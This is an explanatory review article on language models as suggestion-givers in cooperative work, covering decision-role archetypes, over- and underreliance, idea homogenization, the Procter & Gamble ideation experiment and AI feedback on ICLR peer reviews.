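# Language models as collaborators in cooperative work: the case for and against AI suggestions

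## What does a language model do as a collaborator in shared work?

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing to predict what comes next, then train it to follow instructions and answer questions. People in offices, hospitals and schools now ask such models for ideas, drafts, comments on a colleague's work and advice on what to do. Each of these outputs is a suggestion that a person may accept, change or reject before it takes effect, and people remain responsible for the result.

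The field that studies such arrangements, computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), is much older than language models. It covers how people work together through computers and the design of systems for that work. In August 1984, Irene Greif of MIT and Paul Cashman of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation held a three-day workshop at Endicott House in Dedham, Massachusetts. The twenty participants came from different fields but shared an interest in how people work, and they coined the term there, as Grudin recounts in *Computer-Supported Cooperative Work*. *Workshop on Computer-Supported Cooperative Work* (Cashman and Greif, 1984) contains the transcript and readings. The first CSCW conference followed in 1986.

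In *CSCW*, Richter, Koch and Prilla describe the field's subject as situations in which two or more people depend on one another in a common field of work and use computers to do it. Software for this purpose, known as groupware, changed the idea of a computer from a device for handling data to a shared space, where one person's change becomes part of everybody else's work. Much of the field's knowledge comes from systems that failed. Jonathan Grudin, who published a paper in 1988 on why CSCW applications fail, at first blamed a poor understanding of teams and organisations, and expected people to overcome it quickly. By 2015 he thought the problem had persisted because the situations kept getting more complex and more people needed to understand them. That history is a good reason to study what happens to a suggestion throughout a team, as well as the quality of its text.

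### One suggestion, from request to effect

In an invented example, Marta coordinates a small exhibition at a town museum. Eleven paintings are coming on loan, and a registrar, a carpenter and a technician plan their weeks around the schedule she sends. She gives a language model her meeting notes and asks it for a day-by-day plan.

The request already limits what can go right. Marta's notes leave out the technician's maintenance calendar, so the model has nothing to go on there. (Some office programs skip this step and offer a draft whenever a meeting ends, in which case nobody has decided that the task suited a model at all.)

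The output arrives in seconds. It includes a step nobody raised at the meeting, a day for the crates to adjust to the gallery's temperature before anyone opens them. It also puts the delivery on a Tuesday when the climate control will be off for servicing, and both entries are worded with equal certainty.

Marta then reviews the suggestion and sees at once that the extra day is sensible. She checks the dates against her notes and they match, but she misses the clash because her notes have the same gap as the schedule. She quickly decides to adopt the suggestion as her schedule, moves one item, and sends it.

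Colleagues then start to rely on the plan. The carpenter books a van. The registrar might have caught the problem if she had drawn up the dates herself, but she assumes Marta has checked them. The plan is now part of the group's common ground, the things its members know that they all know, although none of them worked it out. Correcting it would now take several phone calls.

Marta is the human in the loop in this sequence, meaning the person who must review or decide before the model's output takes effect. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI use a looser definition, which Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a law firm's summary, quotes as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". Marta could have met that definition without reading a line, because it requires only that she be able to intervene.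 In a checklist on automated decisions, the EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection supervisor, notes that the effectiveness of human oversight depends significantly on how an organisation designs it and carries it out, and asks for more formal checks where the risk to people is high.

The extra day for the crates illustrates the case for suggestions. A model can supply knowledge that nobody on the team has, and more options than a tired team would think of. It can also quickly review work that would otherwise get no second look. The Tuesday delivery illustrates the case against, since errors in fluent text are easy to miss. Other harms build up over many suggestions. Teams that consult the same kind of model may drift towards the same ideas, and a coordinator who no longer draws up schedules may lose the skill she needs to check one. When a plan fails, each colleague may believe that somebody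 else had checked it. Both examples come from the same schedule, so whether suggestions do more good than harm depends a good deal on the task and the model's role in it.

### Seventeen roles

Marta asked for a finished product and reviewed it afterwards, but there are other ways to share work with a model. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 in which a language model supported a human decision. The largest group, 29 papers, came from medicine. The review sorted the set-ups into 17 archetypes, or recurring patterns in how people and models share a decision, and 48 of the papers combined at least two. Five of the archetypes differ clearly in who proposes, who decides and in what order.

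With a *role taker*, the model answers first. The user gives it an instruction such as "you are a radiologist", adds the case, and then accepts or refuses the answer. This is easy to set up and very common, but the evidence that the assigned role improves accuracy is mixed. It also leaves the user little to do. Chappidi and colleagues place most role takers towards the AI-control end of their scale, because people can simply defer to the answer.

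In a *second opinion*, the person usually decides first, and the model then gives a verdict on the same case. The designer has to choose whether the model receives the person's decision or only the case.

*Counterargument* also starts with a human decision, but the model then argues for the next best alternative. Doctors do something similar in differential diagnosis. In one experiment in the review, a "devil's advocate" that argued against an AI's recommendation helped groups decide more accurately. When it mainly argued against the group's majority, it had little effect on how well the group used AI advice.

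An *implicit reasoner* offers considerations or directs a student to relevant material, without giving a verdict. The person both proposes and decides. Only two of the 113 papers used this approach, and one found that the added effort led people to discard the advice disproportionately often.

A *consensus generator* is used late, after several people have given their views. The model merges these views into one statement, which the group accepts or amends. All the ideas come from the people, but any that the statement omits may never come up again.

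Chappidi and colleagues then tested whether the role changes what the model produces. They took 100 reports of chest scans from Stanford Hospital, 50 with a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and 50 without. To leave the harder cases, they had excluded every report that mentioned an embolism by name. They gave each report to one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, many times, with different instructions around the same text.

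Accuracy ranged from 87% to 95% depending on the role. When giving a second opinion, the model identified 45 of the 50 real clots if the prompt stated that a doctor had found one, and 40 if it stated that the doctor had found none. In six of the 100 reports, the model's verdict matched the doctor's whichever finding the prompt gave. A second opinion is of little use if it repeats the doctor's mistakes, and a missed clot leaves a patient untreated.

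The model's explanations changed just as easily. For one report, the researchers asked it to explain a positive reading and then a negative one. It cited the same small defect in an artery both times, first as a sign of embolism and then as possibly too slight for a diagnosis.

Six reports in a hundred is a modest number, and GPT-4o is an old model by now. No doctor took part, so the test doesn't show how a reviewer would respond to what they receive. Still, it suggests keeping the first opinion out of the prompt as an easy precaution. Doing so may worsen models' performance on tasks that call for refined judgement, where one paper in the review found that human input helped.

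### When a suggestion counts as help

Whether any of these roles helps depends on what the person and model together are compared with. Augmentation means that the person does better with the model than alone. Synergy, sometimes called complementarity, means that the two together do better than either would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) compares synergy to strong synergy in human groups, where the group does better than its best member.

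People can make two kinds of error when they use a model's suggestions. Overreliance is accepting a wrong suggestion, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring a right one. An example with invented numbers shows how these errors interact. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions, sees the model's suggestion for each one, and may then change the answer.

| Person's first answer | Model's suggestion | Questions | Right in the end | Lost through |
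|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | – |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 | Overreliance: 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | Underreliance: 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | – |
| **Total** | | **100** | **78** | |

Alone, the person scores 70 and the model 80. Together they score 78, which is better than the person alone (augmentation) but not better than the model alone (no synergy). The person corrected six of the model's wrong answers but replaced eight of its right answers with wrong ones, so accepting every suggestion unread would have scored two points more. Perfect judgement about which suggestions to accept would have raised the score to 90.

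The two middle rows follow the scheme in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which counts overreliance only where a person gives up a right answer for a wrong one. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for the skill that would close the gap to 90. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adopts a definition of it as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Raees and Papangelis warn against measuring it by how much people trust a system or how often they follow its advice. A person who accepts everything from an accurate model will do well on most questions without judging any of them.

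Underreliance gets less study, though *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes it as potentially just as harmful. It was the more common error in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, while wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The second figure rose above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

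The average result across the research is much like the invented example. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. An effect size, here Hedges' g, expresses the difference between two groups in units of the normal spread of scores, so that studies with different measures can be averaged together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. Results varied widely between studies, and the experiments that tested the AI alone may not be typical. But the same three researchers had found the same pattern in 2024, when most of the systems studied were older kinds of AI.

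People and machines can do better together than either does alone. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, cites an experiment on identifying chemical compounds with certain properties. Chemists alone were right about 66% of the time and the machine about 72%. When the chemists' intuition guided which data the machine gathered, accuracy rose to about 76%.

### Tool, assistant or collaborator

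Researchers disagree about what to call these systems, partly over the question of responsibility. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers "supertool". According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), he thinks talk of teammates damages design because it leads to systems that mimic human company and makes it unclear who is responsible, whereas a tool leaves control with its user. Sarkar (2023) also objects on moral grounds. In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, he argues that crediting the machine with labour takes credit from the people whose work trained it, such as the Kenyan workers who labelled data for ChatGPT's toxicity filters for less than two dollars an hour.

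Defenders of "teammate" reply that a teammate need not be the equal of a human. McCarthy, who leans towards their side, reviews proposals to use human-animal teams as the model. A search dog, for example, has abilities that its handler lacks, and nobody expects it to think like a person. He adds that users will treat such software as a teammate whatever its designers call it. *Towards AI as Colleagues* (2025) describes newer systems in which several models take separate roles, critique one another's output and coordinate plans, which is closer to teamwork than to using a tool. A third camp avoids both "teammate" and "tool", speaks of "joint activity", and measures how well people and machines perform together. "Assistant" is the usual compromise, since it implies that the model shares the work while a person stays in charge.

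Practitioners seem to care less about which of these words is used than about a clear division of duties. For *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. The interviewees were mostly comfortable with a model making suggestions and a person deciding. They also valued a model that acted more like a colleague for brainstorming, where ideas stay provisional. They hesitated when nobody could establish who was responsible for the outcome, and some teams abandoned a system for that reason even though they expected it to perform well. One engineer recalled of a project, "The breakthrough wasn't making the model better. It was making the role clearer." These interviews record what people find acceptable and cannot show which arrangement produces better work. They suggest that a team should settle who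 decides and who answers for the result before it argues about what to call the model, although calling it an employee brings its own difficulties.

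## Do a model's suggestions lead to better ideas?

The designers whom Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais interviewed were most willing to treat a model as a colleague when brainstorming. A team can easily discard a bad idea, and combinations of people and AI have generally done better at creating things than at making decisions. Experiments mostly find that a model's suggestions improve each person's ideas but also make different people's ideas more alike, which matters much more to some teams than to others.

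### The Procter & Gamble experiment

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) describe a detailed test at Procter & Gamble, which makes consumer goods such as nappies and razors. They ran a one-day online workshop there between May and July 2024 with 791 professionals, some from research and development (R&D) and the rest from the commercial side. The participants worked on real problems from their own part of the business, such as the need for a new product or package, and knew that the best proposals would go to its leaders.

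The experiment randomly assigned participants to work alone or in pairs, with or without access to AI. Each pair had one R&D employee and one commercial employee, the company's usual combination for early product work. People in the AI groups had a chat tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 (GPT-4o in the July sessions) and an hour's training with it. Everyone wrote five ideas, chose one and developed it into a full proposal. Experts with business and technology backgrounds then rated each proposal from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it or whether they had used AI.

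| Arrangement | Proposals | Quality gain over one person without AI (standard deviations) | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | – | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

The gains in the third column amount to roughly 6%, 10% and 10% on the experts' scale. On this task, one person with AI did about as well as two people without it.

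The evidence that the model helped people who already had a colleague is much weaker. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 standard deviations above pairs without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). If AI made no difference to pairs, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in four. The experiment therefore gives a company less reason to expect gains from AI if its staff already develop products in pairs than if they work alone.

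Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the same gap to estimate how AI helped people working alone. Pairs gained 0.15 from AI and individuals gained 0.37, so perhaps 40% of the individuals' gain came from help that pairs could also use, and 60% from AI replacing what a partner would have contributed. They call this split indicative, and it depends on the 0.15 figure, which is uncertain.

The last column of the table matters to companies that launch only a few of the ideas they collect. Pairs with AI reached the top tenth more than twice as often as individuals without AI. Their lead over pairs without AI could again be due to chance (p = 0.19), but the result is some reason to keep the second person, even when one person with a model seems good enough on average.

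One objection is that the raters may have rewarded polish. Individuals without AI wrote proposals averaging about 380 words, while those with AI averaged about 890, and many participants took more than three quarters of their sentences from the model's output. Dell'Acqua and colleagues reply that longer proposals did not earn higher ratings among people without AI. They also found that the five initial ideas were already better in the AI groups, before anyone had developed them. The second finding is more persuasive, because a short idea leaves less room for polish. Experts also rated the AI groups' proposals as more novel, though no more feasible.

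### Technical and commercial proposals

The experts also scored how technical each proposal was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Among people working alone without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, both groups proposed a similar mix of the two.

The pairs' proposals showed a similar change. Without AI, they clustered towards either the technical or the commercial end, probably because the more influential partner's outlook prevailed. With AI, they formed a single cluster, though they were about as technical on average as without AI.

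Employees who regularly worked on new products gained 0.43 from working alone with AI and 0.31 from working with a human partner without AI. Those who seldom did such work gained 0.32 from AI, but only 0.02 from a partner with as little experience. The model apparently supplied some of what an experienced colleague would have known. The workshop can't show whether the less experienced employees learned any of it or only used it that day.

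Technical, commercial and mixed proposals scored about equally well, so the ratings are no evidence that AI improved the proposals by balancing them. Balance may be valuable mainly later, when a proposal has to satisfy both departments.

### Producing ideas and choosing among them

Participants had to write five ideas before developing one, which let the researchers separate two skills. AI clearly helped them produce ideas. The average quality of the five went up, and the gap between the best and worst stayed about the same.

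Groups with AI were worse at picking their best idea. They succeeded about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI and 20% for a blind pick from five. The ideas chosen with AI were still better, because people were choosing from a better set.

Some invented scores show how that works. Suppose a pair without AI has ideas worth 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 points. It picks the best one half the time and otherwise picks one of the others at random, so it averages 6.0 points. A pair with AI has ideas worth one point more each (5, 6, 6, 7 and 8) but picks the best one only 37% of the time, so it averages about 6.7. If it had chosen as well as the pair without AI, it would have averaged 7.0, so its poorer choices lost about a quarter of the one-point gain.

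Dell'Acqua and colleagues offer several explanations, none of which they tested directly. A language model tends to agree with its user where a colleague might object. People may also understand and judge an idea less well when they haven't worked it out themselves. Participants with AI were in fact less confident in their results than people working alone without it, and were 9 percentage points less likely to expect a place in the top tenth. The result is weak evidence about how well a model would choose, because participants may not have asked it to.

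The pairs with AI had two people choosing among the ideas, and they still did worse than pairs without AI, so letting the model produce ideas and people choose may not be enough. A colleague who has seen the same ideas come from the same model may not be much of a check on them. It would be worth testing whether someone who had no part in producing the ideas chooses better.

### How far the result reaches

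The experiment lasted one day in one company, and most partners didn't know each other. Established teams, which debate and rework a proposal over weeks, may behave differently. Participants with AI reported a larger rise in enthusiasm and energy than those without, but one day's use is weak evidence of how people would feel after a year. Nobody has followed the proposals to market. Procter & Gamble supported the Harvard institute that worked on the study, and one of the researchers had earlier been a paid consultant to the company, though the researchers state that they kept full independence.

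Other limits probably make the benefit look smaller than it would be today. GPT-4 is an old model, and most participants had little practice with such tools. The cap of five ideas also removed a clear advantage of using a model, which can produce fifty ideas as easily as five. With more ideas, the best one would be better, but there would also be more to sort through, and sorting went less well with AI.

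The average gain across many experiments is smaller. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found that people with AI produced more creative work than people without it (Hedges' g = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.53). The gain is modest and somewhat fragile, since leaving out just one study can make the interval include zero.

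AI working alone was about as creative as people working alone (a difference of −0.05), but the results varied widely between tasks. The models did better than people at listing unusual uses for everyday objects, a standard test of creativity, and clearly worse at creative writing. Studies favourable to AI also seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this would put AI ahead by 0.36. None of this establishes synergy, because Holzner and colleagues didn't pool comparisons between people with AI and AI alone. They mention recent work in which adding a person to the AI brought no significant gain.

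The benefit went mainly to people without special training. Laypeople gained 0.65, while the averages for academics and business professionals were close to zero. The Procter & Gamble result came from experienced professionals, but it can be reconciled with these averages. The estimate for business professionals is very imprecise, with an interval from −0.58 to 0.54. The task also matters. Procter & Gamble's staff were developing products, and studies of product ideas showed a gain of 0.74, against 0.05 for creative writing.

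Oddly, people in the meta-analysis gained more from GPT-3.5 than from the stronger GPT-4, which showed no clear benefit. The studies of each model used different tasks and participants, so this result isn't good evidence that better models help people less. The studies support the claim that suggestions can help people have better ideas, but all the models they tested date from before May 2025, so the size of the benefit with current models is unknown.

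### Better ideas that resemble one another

In an endnote, Dell'Acqua and colleagues add that the proposals made with AI were closer to one another in meaning than those made without it. This is compatible with their finding that the ideas varied just as much in quality, because proposals for the same thing, such as refill packs, can range from excellent to hopeless.

Researchers use the term "homogenization" for this fall in variety across people who use the same kind of model. It can happen even while each person's work improves. In an invented example, six employees of Marta's museum each propose an event for teenagers. Without a model, they propose six different events. With one, each proposal is rated one point higher, but four of the six are for an escape room.

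| | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Different ideas among the six proposals | 6 | 3 |
| Pairs of proposals with the same idea, out of 15 | 0 | 6 |

Each employee has a good reason to use the model. But the museum's director now has three events to choose from instead of six, and if the fire officer forbids escape rooms, only two proposals are left. No employee can see the problem by looking at their own proposal.

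Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, brought this concern to researchers' attention and compared it to a social dilemma, in which what is best for each person leaves the group worse off. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. One group had no AI, a second could ask GPT-4 for one starting idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

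Raters found the stories 5.4% more novel when the writer could get one idea and 8.1% more novel when the writer could get five. Writers who did poorly on a word test of creativity gained the most, and those who did very well gained almost nothing. The software then compared the stories' meanings by turning each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and calculating how close each embedding was to the average of the others in its group.

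Doshi and Hauser found that stories written with access to one AI idea were closer to their group's average than stories written without AI were, by 0.87 points on a scale of 100. That is about a tenth of the range of the stories without AI, which covered only 8.1 points. The shift was slightly smaller with access to five ideas. Stories in both AI groups were also about 5% closer to the model's ideas, which suggests that writers stayed near the ideas they received.

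Two meta-analyses have since confirmed the direction of the effect, but they differ on its size. Holzner and colleagues put the loss of diversity at 0.86, which most researchers would call large, but this figure comes from only six comparisons in four studies and drops to 0.66 without the most extreme of them. De Rooij and Biskjaer had 61 effect sizes from 19 studies by April 2026, and they report a small effect in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026). Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts it at 0.33 on a nearly identical measure. The newer figure deserves more weight because it rests on far more evidence.

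According to de Rooij and Biskjaer, people's work converged more when they had to solve a defined problem than when they could give almost any answer. In a news report on the study, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, Dolan (2026) gives improving public transport as an example of a defined problem and listing uses for a paperclip as an open one. Most requests at work are more like the transport problem, so the average effect may understate how much work converges in offices.

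The meta-analysis also included essays and artworks made outside the laboratory before and after AI tools became common, and the later work was slightly less varied too. In some experiments, people's ideas stayed more alike on a later task done without AI. Few studies have examined either point, and de Rooij and Biskjaer consider the evidence that the effect lasts preliminary. If it holds up, working without AI at the next meeting would not be enough to restore the variety of a team's ideas.

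Giving each person a different company's model wouldn't help much either. Dolan also describes an experiment by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, who gave the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. A single chatbot did as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did, probably because developers train their models on much the same text. When Wenger and Kenett raised the randomness of the output to get more variety, they got nonsense.

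How much a narrower pool of ideas matters depends on what the team wants from it. Marta needs one schedule that works, and it does her no harm if a museum in the next town has a similar one. A company that invites proposals from hundreds of employees does so to hear different ideas, so it loses more when the proposals are alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that their results show a change in where variety occurs, not a loss of creativity. That is a fair account of individuals' work, which often improves. But a small effect on each proposal adds up when nearly everyone uses similar models, leaving less variety for whoever has to choose from the pool.

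### Who has the first idea

Some of the narrowing seems to come from how people divide the work with the model. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. They randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working. In the first, the model came up with the idea, outlined, drafted and edited, and the student could only approve or reject its output. In the second, the student came up with the idea and outline, then left the drafting and editing to the model. In the third, the student and the model worked together at every stage.

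Students who only approved or rejected the model's suggestions did worst. The change in their stories' quality from one day to the next was 0.43 points less favourable, on a seven-point scale, than for students who worked with the model throughout. Raters found their stories less interesting than those the same students had written without AI. The stories were also more alike in genre and content. Students who supplied the idea and the outline avoided the clearest of these losses and took no longer to complete the whole task.

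The model was already very old when the study appeared in November 2026, and a current one might write a better story unaided. The rules were also stricter than in normal work, since students in the approving group could not add ideas. Still, a model that supplies everyone's starting point would probably make their work more similar, which fits with Doshi and Hauser's finding that writers stayed close to the idea they received. An easy precaution is to think of one's own idea before consulting the model.

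### Do several model roles widen the range?

Another approach is to give a single model several roles, each with its own instructions, in the hope that a simulated engineer and a simulated marketing analyst will suggest different things. *Towards AI as Colleagues* describes one such system, MultiColleagues, and an experiment with it.

The user picks a few AI "colleagues", such as a user researcher, a system architect and a market analyst, and gives them a problem. The colleagues comment in turn and respond to each other. After each comment, the user can join in, let the discussion continue or call a simulated facilitator, who sums up and asks whether to keep exploring. A button switches the group from collecting ideas to narrowing them down.

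Twenty people, mostly students, each brought a problem of their own and spent about ten minutes on it with MultiColleagues and ten with ordinary ChatGPT. Half started with MultiColleagues. Both systems ran on GPT-4o, so any difference came from the way the conversation was set up.

People explored more widely with several simulated colleagues than with ChatGPT. Their own contributions averaged 6.45 subtopics per main topic with the colleagues and 3.50 with ChatGPT. They also voluntarily wrote about twice as many words and stayed longer with the colleagues. One explanation from the interviews is that ChatGPT gave a long, complete answer at once, which left people with little to add. The simulated colleagues offered a point or two at a time, which encouraged people to join in.

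Participants also thought that their ideas were better and more novel with MultiColleagues, rating them 5.95 out of 7, against 4.97 with ChatGPT. But when another language model, GPT-5, rated the ideas' originality, MultiColleagues scored 3.78 out of 5 and ChatGPT 3.59, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = .202). The researchers hadn't checked GPT-5's scores against human ones, so this doesn't prove that the ideas were equally original. The participants' ratings are weak evidence too, because enjoying a lively discussion can bias people's judgment of the ideas it produced.

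So several roles can widen the range of ideas that one person considers. This experiment couldn't measure whether they also keep different people's ideas from becoming too similar, because each participant chose a different problem. The simulated colleagues all ran on one model and sometimes sounded alike. If a thousand employees consulted the same simulated market analyst, they might all explore more widely and still end up with much the same ideas.

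*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) comes closer to testing this. It followed up Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, but drew the AI's plot ideas from a deliberately varied set of simulated characters. Stories by writers who received one plot idea were more varied than stories written without AI. Stories by writers who received five were also more varied, but that difference could have been due to chance. The study was smaller than the original, and its researchers present it as a proof of concept. It suggests that AI makes stories more alike partly because it gives every writer the same kind of starting point, which a designer can change.

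Having more voices also has drawbacks. Some users of MultiColleagues had to keep bringing the discussion back to the subject. One user with a specific machine learning problem got little from colleagues in other professions and would have preferred several machine learning specialists who disagreed. Others wanted answers as detailed as ChatGPT's. Several planned to use MultiColleagues to look for an idea and then ChatGPT to work it out.

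## Do suggestions improve reviewing, teaching and customer support?

The Procter & Gamble staff used a model for one day, on proposals that the company was free to drop. Other researchers have tested suggestions in everyday work that somebody else is waiting for, such as a review of a paper, a comment on homework or an answer about a refund. The suggestions mostly led people to write more, and often to write more clearly or answer faster. Few of the studies measured whether suggestions also improved people's judgment, which is harder to establish.

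### Comments on a reviewer's comments

Before a scientific conference accepts a paper, several researchers read it, score it and write reviews for its authors. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, received 11,603 papers for its 2025 meeting, 61% more than the year before. Each needed about four reviews, and authors at such conferences increasingly complain that reviews are short and vague. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial of a system that advised ICLR's reviewers on how to improve their reviews.

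The system started an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, which left the reviewer time to fix typing errors. It gave two copies of a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, the text of the paper and the review, but not the reviewer's scores. Each copy separately listed the review's vague criticisms, rude remarks, and questions that the paper already answered, with a suggestion for each. A third copy merged the two lists, a fourth removed suggestions that were inaccurate, unclear or petty, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. The designers wanted the system to improve the reviewer's criticisms, not to add new ones.

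Language models then tested whether the suggestions were constructive, addressed the reviewer, did more than repeat the reviewer's words, and had the right format. If any test failed, the whole process ran again. After a second failure the reviewer received no suggestions, which happened with 829 reviews. Another 2,692 reviews needed none. None of these tests checked whether a suggestion was true of the paper, so accuracy depended on the fourth model.

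Only the reviewer and the conference's chairs could see the advice. Reviewers knew that a model had written it, and they could revise their review or ignore it. The system couldn't edit the review itself. In one case, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system generated a comment that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

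The researchers randomly selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews to receive suggestions, and 18,946 did. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, compared with 9% in the control group. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 3.5 again to compare the original and revised texts, and estimated that reviewers had adopted 12,222 suggestions, about 18% of those they received.

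| | Not selected for suggestions | Selected for suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of the review (words) | 7 | 21 |
| Average length of the authors' reply (words) | 807 | 855 |
| Average length of the reviewer's answer to it (words) | 110 | 116 |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The last row compares papers with no selected reviews to papers with at least one, and that difference could be due to chance. The differences in the other rows are too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

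Two AI researchers also compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. All 100 reviews came from people who had adopted more than 60% of their suggestions, so this is a strong result for reviewers who take the advice, but it doesn't describe the average recipient. The revised reviews were probably longer too, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that length sways people who rate reviews.

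The trial shows that suggestions made reviews longer and, where reviewers used them, clearer, but it doesn't show that the conference made better decisions about papers. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a blog post for the conference, Zou and Thakkar regard the similar acceptance rates as consistent with the system's purpose, which was to improve the discussion and not to argue for or against a paper. The acceptance rate is also a poor measure of the quality of decisions, because a conference can accept the same share of papers and choose better or worse ones.

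In 2014 another machine learning conference, NeurIPS, had two committees judge the same papers independently, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Repeating that experiment with and without suggestions would test more directly whether clearer reviews make decisions more consistent, though consistent decisions can still be wrong.

The ICLR system may also have had little chance to improve decisions. It rarely commented on reviewers' misunderstandings, because its designers required it to be certain of an error and to quote the passage that proved it. This requirement probably prevented many false corrections, but it also meant that most of the advice concerned vague wording, which may harm a good paper less than a reviewer's misreading does.

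### How the reviewers saw it

Many reviewers were lukewarm about the advice. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 reviewers who had received it and interviewed nine. Survey respondents rated its relevance at 4.5 and its usefulness at 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The usefulness rating was not clearly different from neutral.

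Reviewers' usual complaint was that the suggestions were generic. "If you're going to tell me 'to be more detailed,' then tell me how," one said. Yet some of the same reviewers acknowledged that the advice had made their reviews more specific or more polite. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that reviewers see their job as judging whether work is new and sound, while the system helped with phrasing, which they found easy. Several would have preferred help finding earlier papers or checking facts.

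Timing also mattered, because the advice came after people had finished their reviews and some resented criticism at that stage. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. Participants didn't report feeling less accountable for their reviews. This is unsurprising, since the model only commented on what they had already written.

The sample is small, and its reviewers were probably more willing to revise than most, since 57% reported revising their reviews, about twice the rate in the trial. ICLR's reviewers as a whole may well have been more indifferent.

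### When a model helps write the review

Reviewers were already using language models on their own before ICLR offered them one. For *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran all 28,028 reviews from the 2024 conference through GPTZero, a commercial program that estimates whether a model wrote a text. The program also flagged 1.7% of reviews from before ChatGPT existed, which must have been false alarms. After subtracting this false-alarm rate, the researchers estimated that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews. Nearly half the papers had at least one flagged review.

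The flagged reviews scored papers slightly higher than other reviews of the same papers did, by 0.14 points on a scale from 1 to 10. When two reviews of a paper gave different scores and only one was flagged, the flagged review had the higher score 53.4% of the time.

A difference that small can still decide whether a borderline paper is accepted. To estimate how often it did, Russo Latona and colleagues paired each paper that had exactly one flagged review with a similar paper that had none. Both papers had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores were identical. The conference accepted the papers with a flagged review 3.1 percentage points more often. Among borderline papers, the acceptance rate was 73.6% without a flagged review and 4.9 points higher with one.

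The researchers interpret these gaps as effects of AI assistance, but nobody randomly assigned reviewers to use AI. People who turn to a model may already be more generous or less sure of their opinion. Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. The detector also can't distinguish a reviewer who used a model to polish the English from one who pasted in its whole verdict.

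The evidence is compatible with models affecting decisions when they help write a review but not when they only comment afterwards, though it is too thin to establish this. The 2025 trial found a 1.5-point gap in acceptance in the same direction. Chance could explain the gap, but the trial can't rule out a small real effect.

### Unrequested reviews for 31,000 papers

Reviewers at ICLR give feedback on finished work, but authors often need it earlier, and not all of them have knowledgeable colleagues to ask. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could provide this earlier feedback. The study used 31,020 preprints (papers posted online before formal review) from 150 fields. For a randomly chosen half, the authors received an email in mid-2024 with a private link to a model's review of their paper, suggestions for a title and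 a grammar check. The other authors received nothing.

Over the next month, authors who got the email posted 0.044 revised versions per paper, compared with 0.039 for the others. Wang and colleagues report this as a 12.55% increase. The difference is about five extra revisions per thousand papers, or roughly 80 across the 15,542 papers in the emailed group.

It makes sense that the effect would be small, because the email arrived one to five months after the authors had posted their papers, and many of them probably never opened it. The average includes those people, so the effect on those who read the feedback was presumably larger. The email may also have prompted some revisions just by reminding authors of an unfinished paper. Wang and colleagues doubt this is the whole explanation, partly because the revisions leaned towards substantive changes, though the evidence for that pattern was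 only suggestive.

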